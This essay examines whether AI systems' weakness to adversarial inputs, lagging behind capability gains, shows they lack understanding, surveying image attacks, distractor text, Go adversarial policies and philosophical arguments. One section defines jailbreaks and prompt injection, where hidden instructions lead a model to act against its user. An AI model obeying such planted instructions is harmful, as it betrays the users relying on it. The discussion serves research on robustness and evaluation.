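# Adversarial robustness, capability gains and machine understanding

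## Average-case performance, worst-case performance and evidence of understanding

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that an AI system gets it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. Researchers have studied such inputs for more than twenty years, mostly as a security problem, and these inputs also bear on whether machines understand what they process. Larger and more capable models do far better than their predecessors on typical inputs, but their resistance to inputs chosen to make them fail has improved less and not as steadily. Some researchers take this gap as a sign that the models lack understanding. Others think the gains on typical inputs are what count, or that failures under attack measure something other than understanding.

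*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the field's terms from the US standards agency NIST, traces the idea back to theoretical work of 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. Interest grew sharply in 2013, when two groups independently found a way to fool neural networks, the programs that learn from examples and underlie most current AI. One group described its work in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). It took photographs that the image classifier AlexNet labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would alter the label. The altered pictures look the same as the originals to a person, but AlexNet labelled all the published examples "ostrich". The group coined the term "adversarial example", and also found that an image altered to fool one network often fools others.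 In their tests on handwritten digits, a second network mislabelled from 2 to 87 percent of the altered images.

Text needs a different approach, because changing a single word can change the meaning. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) left the original paragraph unchanged and added a sentence at the end. In their best-known example, a system is asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII and correctly answers John Elway. After they add a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the system answers Jeff Dean. Across sixteen published systems, the average F1 score (a measure of word overlap between the system's answer and the correct one) fell from 75 to 36 percent.

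Those systems are long obsolete, and newer ones can handle a lot of irrelevant information. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested freely available language models on short logic problems padded with irrelevant rules. Some models, including Qwen3.5-9B, still solved every problem with 128 such rules added, while the accuracy of a larger version of DeepSeek-R1 dropped to 65 percent at 64 rules. A deliberate search still finds odd failures. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) found that adding a remark about how much cats sleep changed DeepSeek V3's answer to a coin-flipping problem from the correct 7/128 to 7/32. The cat sentence alone had no effect on the stronger DeepSeek R1. When three such sentences were tried and any one success was enough, the error rate tripled from 1.5 to 4.5 percent, which still left more than 95 percent of the answers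 right.

### Two kinds of accuracy

Call the system $f$, and let $x$ be an input drawn at random from the ordinary run of cases, with right answer $y$. Average-case accuracy is the probability that the system gets it right:

$$\text{average-case accuracy} = P\,[\,f(x) = y\,]$$

Now let $S(x)$ be the set of everything an attacker may turn $x$ into, including $x$ itself. Robust accuracy is the probability that the answer stays right for every member of that set:

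$$\text{robust accuracy} = P\,[\,f(x') = y \ \text{ for every } x' \in S(x)\,]$$

Robust accuracy counts a system as failing on a picture if it misclassifies even one permitted version, however many others it gets right. Robust accuracy can therefore never exceed average-case accuracy, because the unaltered picture is always one of the permitted versions. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) states the same relationship in terms of errors, and adds that the two error rates are equal when the attacker may change nothing.

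Suppose a system answers 95 of 100 test questions correctly. An attacker then tries to alter each of those 95 so that the system gets it wrong, and succeeds with 65, leaving 30 correct. The system's average-case accuracy is 95 percent, its robust accuracy is 30 percent, and its robustness gap, the difference between the two, is 65 percentage points.

The attack success rate is more ambiguous. The attacker broke 65 of the 95 questions the system could answer, or 68 percent. But the system ends up wrong on 70 of all 100 questions, including the 5 it missed before the attack. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that the attack success rate equals one minus robust accuracy only when the system started with a perfect score. If the attacker made a hundred attempts on each of the 95 questions, and only one attempt succeeded on each broken question, the success rate per attempt is 65 in 9,500, or 0.7 percent.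 All these figures describe the same system and attack, so researchers who report a success rate need to specify what it counts.

The number 30 counts the questions that survived this attacker, and a better attacker might have left 20. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of image classifiers by robust accuracy, therefore treats every such measurement as an upper bound. Mathematical guarantees can provide a lower bound, but it is often far below the true figure, which is usually infeasible to calculate exactly.

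### Ordinary data, hard data and adaptive attack

Discussions of robustness often treat three different tests as one. The ordinary test measures average-case accuracy, which is the share of correct answers on new inputs from the same source as the training data. Most benchmark scores are of this type, and a score that covers many tasks serves as a measure of capability.

A test on hard or shifted data uses inputs that differ from the usual ones, such as blurred photographs or questions with distracting details. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced a well-known image test with 75 combinations of damage type and severity, modelled on the damage that cameras and weather produce. The result is still an average, though over harder cases, because nobody chose the damage to target a particular system. The padded logic problems are also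 tests of this kind, as are the maths problems in *DAGGER* (2026), where irrelevant details lowered the accuracy of even specialised reasoning models by 14 to 20 points. Such tests are static, meaning that every system gets the same questions.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after a defence is complete, using knowledge of that defence. Only this kind of test aims to measure worst-case performance, and it is hard to do well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks on them, and got past all thirteen.

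Neural networks can be far more vulnerable to deliberately chosen changes than to random ones. Szegedy and colleagues covered handwritten digits with random noise until people could hardly read them, and a network still got 51 percent right. Changes about a sixteenth as large, found by searching for errors, reduced accuracy to zero. Random testing can miss such weaknesses. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the fault.

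Jia and Liang's experiment shows what happens in between. On four of their systems, the average F1 score was 76 percent with no added sentence. An added sentence composed without consulting the system brought the scores down to between 39 and 47. When the attacker could try several sentences and keep the most damaging, the average was 31. When a search could string together any ten words it liked, the average was 7. The systems were the same throughout, and what grew was the attacker's freedom to search. (The ten-word strings were gibberish, so that last figure also reflects a stranger kind of input.)

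### What the attacker may do

Robust accuracy is meaningful only for a specified set of permitted changes. If an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, even a perfect classifier would be marked wrong for answering "dog". The threat model specifies what an attacker may change, what they can see and what resources they can use. Carlini and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For images, a common rule is that no pixel value may change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is assumed to be too little to alter what the picture shows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its parameters. A black-box attacker can do little more than send inputs and observe the outputs.

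Chatbots and other language models brought new kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model then follows them against its user's wishes. The formula fits these attacks less neatly. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that a jailbreak has no natural size limit, since a model should not produce harmful text in response to any input, and that someone has to judge whether the text was harmful. Often that judge is another language model, which also makes mistakes. Two studies of jailbreaks can thus disagree because they permitted different attacks or scored the replies differently. Models have still made some progress. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), from an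 expert group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, records falling success rates for prompt injection.

In adversarial training, the oldest defence still in wide use, developers attack a model during training and teach it the right answers to the attacked inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used it to cut a digit classifier's error rate on attacked images from 89 to 18 percent. This result was for one quick attack, and the classifier was still highly confident in most of its mistakes. Vassilev and colleagues count adversarial training among the few defences that have held up, though these defences usually reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Even so, Rando and colleagues consider what they call the "toy" problem of small pixel changes still largely unsolved.

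### Existence and trend

Adversarial examples are well documented. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reports that most networks of a standard type used for images are vulnerable to them. But the existence of adversarial examples shows only that robust accuracy is lower than average-case accuracy at a given moment. Each new model could still close part of the gap until none is left.

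The robustness lag is a trend across models in which average-case performance improves faster than worst-case performance. Whether a lag appears can depend on how improvement is measured. Suppose the system with scores of 95 and 30 has a successor with scores of 99 and 40. Robust accuracy has risen by ten points and average-case accuracy by only four, so there is no lag in points. There is a lag in errors, because the successor eliminates four fifths of the ordinary ones (from 5 down to 1) but only a seventh of those under attack (from 70 down to 60). Both measures are valid. The average-case score had little room left to rise, which is common with strong models and a good reason to look at both measures.

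### What the dispute about understanding is about

Researchers connected adversarial examples with understanding soon after discovering them. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that image classifiers were not learning the true concepts behind the labels, and compared them to a Potemkin village, which is all façade. Jia and Liang designed their test to reward systems that really understood language. Neither paper settled what understanding is, and the question remains open.

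Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) report in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* that AI researchers had until recently generally agreed that their systems did not understand anything in the way people do. Researchers cited brittleness, meaning unpredictable errors and poor generalisation, as a key indicator. That agreement ended with large language models. Some researchers took the models' fluent conversation and high scores on tests of language and reasoning as evidence of understanding, or at least the beginnings of it. Others replied that a system trained only to predict words learns the form of language without the meaning, because it has no experience of the things the words refer to. In a 2022 poll, 480 language researchers split 51% to 49% on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

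High scores alone cannot show that a system understands, as one of Mitchell and Krakauer's examples illustrates. The language model BERT came close to human performance on a test of whether a statement fits an argument. Other researchers then noticed that certain words, such as "not", predicted many of the right answers. When they removed those clues, BERT did about as well as random guessing. This is called shortcut learning, where a system gets the right answers from a pattern in the test that has little to do with what the test was meant to measure.

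The survey dates from the time of GPT-3, and its claims about the limits of language models are out of date, but the questions it leaves open are less dated. One is whether it is simply a mistake to speak of understanding in a machine that only relates words to other words. Another is whether such machines form concepts, meaning internal models of things and their causes, much as people do, and form better ones as they get larger. A third is whether they could instead use a vast amount of statistical detail to do everything that understanding lets people do, and whether that should also be called understanding. People who answer these questions differently can accept every measurement of robustness and still disagree about what it means.

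### When a finding is evidence

A finding is evidence for a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. The size of that difference determines how much the finding should change anyone's confidence in the claim.

Take a hundred imaginary AI systems, half with understanding and half without. Suppose that a system without understanding belongs to a line of models with a robustness lag 80 percent of the time, and a system with understanding 60 percent of the time. (The numbers are invented.) Then 40 of the systems without understanding show the lag, and so do 30 of those with it. Someone who learns that a particular system shows the lag knows that it is one of these 70, and 40 of the 70 lack understanding. So the probability that understanding is absent goes from 50 percent to 57:

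$$P(\text{absent} \mid \text{lag}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5} \approx 0.57$$

The lag is weak evidence here. If only 10 percent of systems with understanding showed it, the same observation would raise the probability that a system lacks understanding to 89 percent. The 80 percent figure for systems without understanding is the same in both cases, so the strength of the evidence depends heavily on how often systems with understanding would show a lag anyway. That rate is hard to estimate. People are the obvious comparison, but Jia and Liang could not test their most damaging attack on people because it requires asking the target too many questions.

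Adding more studies does not solve the problem. Five independent findings, each as weak as the one in the example, would together raise the probability to 81 percent, but five papers that document the same lag in the same family of models are far from independent. After the first, the others mainly confirm that the lag is real. To change the estimate much further, a study has to find something that systems with and without understanding would do at clearly different rates.

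## The view that capability gains are gains in understanding

Some researchers think that what models can do is already good evidence that they understand. Agüera y Arcas (2022), who works on AI at Google, answered the complaint that machine learning is "just statistics" in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, arguing that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". He sees no way to tell "real" understanding from "fake", and suggests dropping the idea of fake understanding until someone finds one. On this view, a model that can do more understands more. One argument for this view starts from how developers train language models, and another from the range of problems the models can solve.

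### The argument from prediction

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a passage. It assigns a probability to every possible token, and training adjusts the model to give more probability to the one that came next. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, said in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting well means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". What people write depends on what they think, feel and know, and Sutskever argued that a system has to work these out to predict their words well enough.

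A web note titled *predicting the next word leads to real understanding* repeats his example of a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the criminal on the last page. Predicting the next word, the criminal's name, seems to require following the plot.

The standard training penalty makes the argument more exact. If a model gives probability $q$ to the word that really comes next, the penalty is $-\log_2 q$ bits. Suppose the novel has ten suspects. A model that knows only the list of names gives each of them 10 percent, for a penalty of 3.3 bits. A model that has worked out the plot and gives the culprit 90 percent gets a penalty of 0.15. More generally, let $p(w)$ be the true probability that word $w$ comes next in a given context, and $q(w)$ the model's estimate. Then

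$$\text{average penalty} = -\sum_w p(w)\log_2 q(w) = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q)$$

$H(p)$ is the uncertainty in the text itself, which no model can remove. $D(p\,\|\,q)$ measures how far the model's estimates are from the true probabilities, and is zero only when the two match. So if a model can match the true probabilities only by following the plot, training favours models that follow the plot.

The argument's weak point is that the penalty is averaged over every word. The culprit's name is one word in a novel of perhaps 100,000, so solving the mystery lowers the average penalty by only about 0.00003 bits per word. A model could therefore predict novels extremely well without ever solving a mystery. Sutskever's claim is about predicting well *enough*, but the argument leaves open how well that is and which rare cases a good predictor may still get wrong.

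Another, older objection is that patterns among words contain nothing about what the words refer to. For example, the fact that "The sandwich contains peanut" usually continues with "butter and jelly" seems to contain no information about what sandwiches are. Potts, Icard and colleagues discuss this objection in the philosophy chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report on large general-purpose models. They consider a thought experiment by Bender and Koller (2020), in which a creature from a very different world intercepts messages between two people and learns to imitate one of them. Bender and Koller expect the creature to eventually reveal its ignorance. Potts and colleagues agree, but point out that the messages could also carry images, sound and sensor readings. The creature could then link words to traces of what they refer to, and its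 remaining difficulty might only be a shortage of data. They conclude that scepticism about future models may be premature, though they know of no proof that such training is sufficient for understanding.

Agüera y Arcas thinks a lot can be learned from text alone. He quotes Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and wrote in detail about colours she knew only through language and association. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training a language model to how a brain learns, which is also by predicting what it will sense next. The best way to predict what follows an encounter with a tiger is to know that tigers pounce and bite. If brains come to understand tigers this way, learning by prediction does not by itself show that a machine understands nothing.

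### The argument from breadth

Teachers test whether a student understands fractions by setting problems the student has not seen before, and Agüera y Arcas notes that researchers test models in much the same way. He told LaMDA, a Google chatbot of the time, that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle "and it broke", and asked what broke. LaMDA answered that the bottle did. When he said he had dropped a violin on a bowling ball, LaMDA answered that the violin broke. The two sentences have the same grammar, so the answer has to come from something other than grammar, such as knowledge of which things are fragile. He adds that no page on the web had described these particular accidents.

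Variety matters because a simple trick can pass a narrow test. In *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, the philosopher Havlík (2023) imagines a program that can draw three shapes in three colours on three backgrounds. Asked for a red circle on the sea, it only has to match the words against a list of 27 combinations, so few people would say it understands the request. Modern systems can draw any number of different red circles on different seas, which no list could cover. Havlík concludes that language models understand language and do not merely simulate understanding, although he accepts that convincing answers alone would not prove this.

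Success on many unrelated kinds of task is much better evidence of understanding than success on one. Suppose a system without understanding has a trick for half of all kinds of task. It would pass a test of any one kind half the time, but would pass tests of ten unrelated kinds only about once in a thousand. A system with understanding would pass all ten far more often. This calculation assumes that the tricks are independent, but a single enormous body of training text might supply all ten.

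How much weight the tests deserve also depends on what understanding is. Potts and colleagues describe a pragmatist view, on which understanding a language is just a reliable disposition to use it correctly. On this view, varied tests measure understanding directly. Other philosophers require the right internal representations, or a grasp of what would make a sentence true, and for them good answers are only indirect evidence. Potts and colleagues observe that when a system beats the human score on a language test, researchers generally decide that the test was flawed. The researchers may be judging the systems unfairly, or they may never have held the pragmatist view.

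### The capability record of late 2026

The argument from breadth can now cite much harder problems than LaMDA's. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s, and OpenAI released another later the same day. The conjecture concerns two quantities that anyone can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. In larger tables the two still differ only in their plus and minus signs. Known methods compute the determinant of an $n \times n$ table in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$. The proofs show that no method built from additions and multiplications can do the same for the permanent. Anthropic's version shows that the number of operations must be at least

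$$2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$$

which eventually exceeds every fixed power of $n$. (The $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times".) Lance Fortnow, writing in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". He also considers the more famous question of P versus NP still far out of reach.

There have been other such successes. Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October, solving 372 major open problems. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists two solved problems in the physics of black holes, three working electronic devices designed from scratch, and a translation of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. In 2022, Fortnow thought AI was a long way from filling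 in the details of his informal proofs. He admits in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself.

Broader measures also show capability gains. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025 on METR's earlier tasks. They found that horizons double about every 3.6 months. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capability index. Its newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above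 the previous best.

Both measure average-case performance. A model with a 27-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks of that length, and the index does not measure how a model performs when someone deliberately searches for failures.

### Shortcuts and new problems

This evidence would be much weaker if the models were using shortcuts, as BERT did when it relied on words like "not" that correlated with the correct answers. Potts and colleagues accept that behavioural tests will always have gaps that let unsophisticated systems pass.

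The best reply comes from new problems. BERT could exploit a pattern in the answers because the test's writers had accidentally left one there. There was no such pattern for VP ≠ VNP, since nobody had written down a proof. A proof also has to be correct, not just look right. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step, and that this certifies them well beyond what a journal would normally demand.

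A sceptic could answer, with some justification, that the models only recombined known methods, since both proofs end with diagonalization, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book". But he describes the step before it as highly nontrivial, and neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, the programme mathematicians had built to attack this problem. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur considers the advance far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before.

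The shortcut objection in its usual form therefore fails for mathematics, but it is harder to dismiss elsewhere. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, works best where a computer can check the answer. The models did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. If capability measures understanding, the models' understanding is uneven. Agüera y Arcas can accept that, because he thinks the understanding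 of a concept can range from superficial to highly nuanced.

The mathematical record also omits failures. According to Fortnow, OpenAI's system solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems it was given. When a checker can reject bad proofs, one sound proof is a success no matter how many attempts failed before it. Under robust accuracy, however, a single failure counts against the system. The same model can therefore do very well on the first measure and badly on the second.

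### Strong and weak versions

The implications of this view for attacks depend on whether understanding should protect a system from them. On a strong version, robustness should increase with capability, because trivial changes do not fool a system that understands. A student who understands probability gives the same answer to a coin-flipping problem whether or not the page also mentions how much cats sleep. If each generation of models understands more than the last, attackers should find fewer distracting remarks of this kind that work.

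The strong version therefore predicts that errors under trivial attacks will fall by roughly the same proportion as ordinary errors. In the earlier example, a system's successor cut ordinary errors from 5 in 100 to 1, so errors under attack should have fallen from 70 in 100 to about 14, but they fell only to 60. The strong version requires both that newer models understand more and that understanding brings robustness, and a lasting lag of that size would mean that at least one of these claims is false. Jailbreaks are a less direct test, since a model might understand a forbidden request and still answer it.

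A defender could say that models become robust only once their understanding is deep enough. That would explain a lag between capability and robustness today, but it is testable only if the defender says how deep is enough. The 2026 proofs make it hard to justify a much higher threshold, at least in mathematics. If a model that can prove VP ≠ VNP still got a coin problem wrong because of an irrelevant remark about cats, it would be hard to attribute the error to a shallow grasp of probability.

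On a weak version of this view, understanding grows with capability, but robustness is a separate property that requires separate work. Sutskever's remarks fit this version better. In the same interview, he compared language models to a self-driving Tesla, which seems able to do everything but still needs to become much more reliable. When asked to imagine that AI had disappointed economically by 2030, he said the most likely reason would be poor reliability. Agüera y Arcas also credits LaMDA with learning common-sense physics but admits that some of its replies were nonsense.

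The weak version is compatible with a lag that grows, shrinks or disappears, so measurements of the lag can neither confirm nor refute it. Its defenders need other evidence, such as success on new problems, and must accept that widespread failure on those problems would count against their view.

In the earlier example of a hundred imaginary systems, the two versions differ on how often a system with understanding would still show a lag. If the strong version is right, such a system rarely would, so a lag is strong evidence that understanding is absent. If the weak version is right, systems with understanding might show a lag almost as often as systems without it, and a lag would then be very weak evidence. Anyone who treats the lag as strong evidence against understanding therefore relies on the strong version's main premise, that understanding brings robustness, and needs an argument for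 it.

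## The view that the robustness lag shows understanding is missing

Other researchers think that understanding does bring robustness, so a lasting lag is a sign that understanding is missing. Their case has four steps:

1. To understand a thing is to track what makes it that thing.
2. A system that tracked those features would give the same answer after any change that leaves them alone.
3. Attackers who search for such changes find them, and the changes alter the system's answer.
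4. This weakness persists as systems become more capable, so the gains in capability came from something other than tracking those features.

A picture from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's 2014 paper illustrates the first three steps. An image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a panda. It then labels the same photograph a gibbon, with 99.3 percent confidence, after a faint pattern of noise is added. The panda's ears and the black patches around its eyes look the same in both versions. If the classifier had relied on those features, the noise should not have changed its label, so it presumably relied on something else.

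The first three steps concern one system at a time, and critics could have applied them to AlexNet in 2013. A defender could reply that the system is just immature, as a medical student who misreads an X-ray because of a smudge may only need more practice. But suppose that later classes of students do far better on ordinary X-rays, and smudges still mislead them almost as often. Lack of practice no longer explains the mistakes, and it starts to look as if the students raised their scores by some method other than reading the bones. The fourth step makes the same argument about AI systems, and the lag provides the evidence of a trend that it needs.

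### How far the critics rely on the trend

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, took the phrase "barrier of meaning" from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who wondered whether AI would ever break through it. In *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (2019), first published in the New York Times in 2018, she argued that AI had run into the barrier. Her phone had transcribed "bareheaded man" as "bear headed man". Vision programs misidentified the furniture in a living room once researchers pasted a small elephant into the corner. Stickers on a stop sign could make a self-driving car's vision system read it as a yield sign. Mitchell concluded that programs were vulnerable to such errors and attacks because they did not understand their inputs in any humanlike way. Her examples show that failures exist, but she offered only a forecast about the trend,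 predicting that deeper networks and larger datasets alone would probably not get past the barrier.

Mitchell soon became more cautious. In *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (2020), a report on a workshop of thirty researchers, she wrote that missing understanding "may underlie" the brittleness, and that researchers were still debating whether more data or more layers would fix it. Two years later, she and Krakauer acknowledged that language models improved significantly with size, although the models still made errors unlike those of people.

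Mitchell's recent work relies less on attacks. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her NeurIPS 2025 talk, she calls a system robust if it still performs well when a question varies in ways that would not affect people's answers. One of her tests uses puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to?", on which GPT-3 had earlier done about as well as people. She and Martha Lewis rewrote the puzzles with a scrambled alphabet, or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did substantially worse. The test is static, however, so it does not measure worst-case performance.

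The same talk calls for researchers to separate what a system can do from what it does under particular conditions, and Mitchell co-wrote a 2026 paper on that distinction. Her conclusion has changed less than her methods. In *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026), she said she did not think language models yet had the "world models" needed to deal with novelty, meaning internal models of how things are and behave. In *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell (2026) stresses how unevenly AI performs on similar problems. She also quotes Sutskever, who had argued that good prediction requires understanding. In autumn 2025 he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

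The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus comes closer to arguing from a trend. In 2022 an amateur beat a superhuman Go program with a strategy that Gleave, McLean and colleagues had found by automated search and described in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023). Marcus responded in *David beats Go-liath* that he had always wondered whether AlphaGo "really and deeply understood Go", and that attacks had exposed such weaknesses in deep learning "time and again". This is evidence that the weakness recurs, but to show a lag, Marcus would have to compare how quickly ordinary errors and errors under attack have declined. A list of successful attacks also leaves out the ones that stopped working.

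By mid-2025 Marcus had a fuller diagnosis. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, he blames the brittleness of language models on their lack of stable, updatable world models. In one of his examples, ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight in chess, but made that move in an actual game. Marcus also quotes the computer scientist Mathieu Acher, who got OpenAI's o3 model to make illegal moves within a few turns and saw "no apparent progress in chess" among general reasoning models. Acher's claim is about a trend, but it covers only one game and models that are now well out of date. Marcus also blames jailbreaks on the lack of world models, which is less convincing because a model can understand a forbidden request and still answer it.

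In *New Ways to Corrupt LLMs*, Marcus (2025) still describes language models as "statistics without comprehension" and predicts that nobody will ever patch all their vulnerabilities. He had earlier allowed that some models might do better on a given task while remaining open to the same general problem. This makes his position hard to test. If each new failure supports it but a repaired one never counts against it, he needs to say what rate of failure would change his mind.

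Garrido-Merchán and Blanco (2022), in *Do Artificial Intelligence Systems Understand?*, cite the panda picture as evidence that neural networks do not understand. They argue that the classifier has learned spurious correlations about pandas and not what being a panda means. But they also accept that training can keep making models more resistant to attack, so they are not arguing from a lag. They think even a fully resistant model would lack understanding because it would have no qualia, the felt qualities of experience. They hold that grasping a meaning takes a subject with an inner life, and that following rules, however complex, is not enough. Their conclusion would stand even if every attack failed, so the attacks do little to support it, and progress on robustness would give them no reason to revise it. They do leave open that researchers might one day build a machine with subjective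 states.

### Tracking without perfection

The first step equates understanding with tracking, but the argument only needs tracking to be necessary for understanding. It therefore survives the objection that a thermostat tracks temperature even though hardly anyone thinks it understands temperature. One participant in Mitchell's workshop gave an example of what this tracking might involve. A machine that understands "jump" could jump when told to, recognise someone else jumping, act out a jump with two fingers, and jump without hitting the ceiling. These cases look different, so a system that handles them all must track what they have in common.

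It is less clear that every kind of mind must track the features people do. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might have a new form of understanding built on statistical correlations at enormous scale. If so, failures under adversarial attack show at most that *humanlike* understanding is missing, which is all Mitchell claimed in her 2018 essay.

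The second step has a bigger problem, because tracking can be reliable without being perfect. Let $C(x)$ stand for the features that make $x$ the thing it is. A perfect tracker satisfies

$$f(x') = f(x) \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } C(x') = C(x)$$

A reliable tracker only has to satisfy this for nearly all such $x'$. If it fails on one variation in a million, an attacker can still defeat it by finding that one. People who understand arithmetic sometimes make mistakes when adding a long column of figures, and nobody concludes that they don't know what addition is. Marcus himself says that world models need not be complete or fully accurate, only stable and trustworthy.

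Critics can reply that it matters which errors a system makes. Someone who knows what pandas look like will mostly go wrong on hard cases, such as a distant animal half hidden by bamboo. The panda with added noise is an easy case for anyone who goes by the ears and eye patches, so a confident error there suggests that the classifier goes by something else. Better tracking should also make such errors rarer. This is a good reply, but it makes the argument depend mostly on whether errors under attack decline as systems improve, and one successful attack then proves little.

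Even deciding which features are irrelevant can be difficult. Mitchell's group tested AI models on visual puzzles in which coloured grids change according to a hidden rule. The models received the grids as text, with a digit for each colour, and Google's Gemini sometimes looked for patterns in the digits themselves. The digits were arbitrary codes that people looking at the colours never saw, but they were part of the puzzle as the model received it. Changing the codes would therefore alter information that the model could reasonably use, even though nothing that matters to a person would change.

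### What the fragile patterns are

The third step assumes that attacks leave the important features unchanged. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, found that this is only partly true of image classifiers. They altered training photographs too slightly for people to notice, but enough for an existing network to mistake each one for something else. They then relabelled each photograph to match the mistake, so a picture of a dog might carry the label "cat". A new network trained on these photographs had to learn from the fragile patterns that the alterations exploited, because the visible subject was now unrelated to the label.

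The team then tested this network on images in which only sturdy patterns, those a classifier relies on after adversarial training, were useful. It scored 21 to 23 percent. Guessing gives 10 percent, and the network should have done no better if the fragile patterns were quirks of the data. In a stricter version with nine kinds of animal, the visible animal consistently pointed to a wrong answer, and the network still scored 22 to 24 percent, compared with 11 percent for guessing. Springer and colleagues conclude that many fragile patterns are small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

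These scores are modest, so other fragile patterns may well be quirks. But the result counts against Garrido-Merchán and Blanco's description of what the panda classifier learned, since a pattern that is part of a panda is not a spurious clue to pandas. A critic can accept this and still say that the classifier weighs the parts badly. People who know what a dog is do not change their minds about a dog in plain view because of a barely visible trace of whiskers. That seems right, but it is a milder criticism, because it grants that the classifier has learned real parts of the concept and faults it only for failing to put them together.

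### What training rewarded

The fourth step is to infer from a lasting weakness that the gains in capability came from something other than tracking. But ordinary training rewards average-case performance and may never have rewarded resistance to attack. Participants in Mitchell's 2018 workshop similarly said that machine-learning programs face no pressure to develop abstract representations that carry over to new tasks. Fragile patterns also help classifiers with ordinary inputs. In the experiments by Springer and colleagues, classifiers with adversarial training scored 87 and 83 percent on the two sets of ordinary images, compared with 94 and 95 percent for the standard ones. On this account, robustness lags because developers trained for ordinary performance, which favors keeping the fragile patterns.

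Critics can answer that this only explains why understanding is missing. If a school rewards only memorised answers, that may be why its pupils do not understand fractions, but it is no reason to think that they do. The objection also creates a problem for defenders of the argument from prediction, who think that training on ordinary text produces understanding without rewarding it directly. If they also believe that understanding brings robustness, they should expect the same training to produce some robustness.

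Go programs offer a partial test because they learn by playing against themselves, so they face an opponent that is trying to beat them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* points out that idealised versions of this training provably lead to play that no opponent can exploit, yet the real programs remained highly vulnerable. So the weakness can survive training that rewards at least some resistance to an opponent. But real self-play falls well short of rewarding worst-case performance. It may cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, where every choice loses to another, and the opponent is likely to share the program's blind spots because it is a copy.

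A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy* raised a different doubt, about memory. If a strategy reliably beat human experts, they would remember it or hear about it, and it would soon stop working, whereas a fixed program keeps losing to it. This helps explain why one program stays vulnerable, but the fourth step compares successive systems, and developers can study old attacks before they train the next one.

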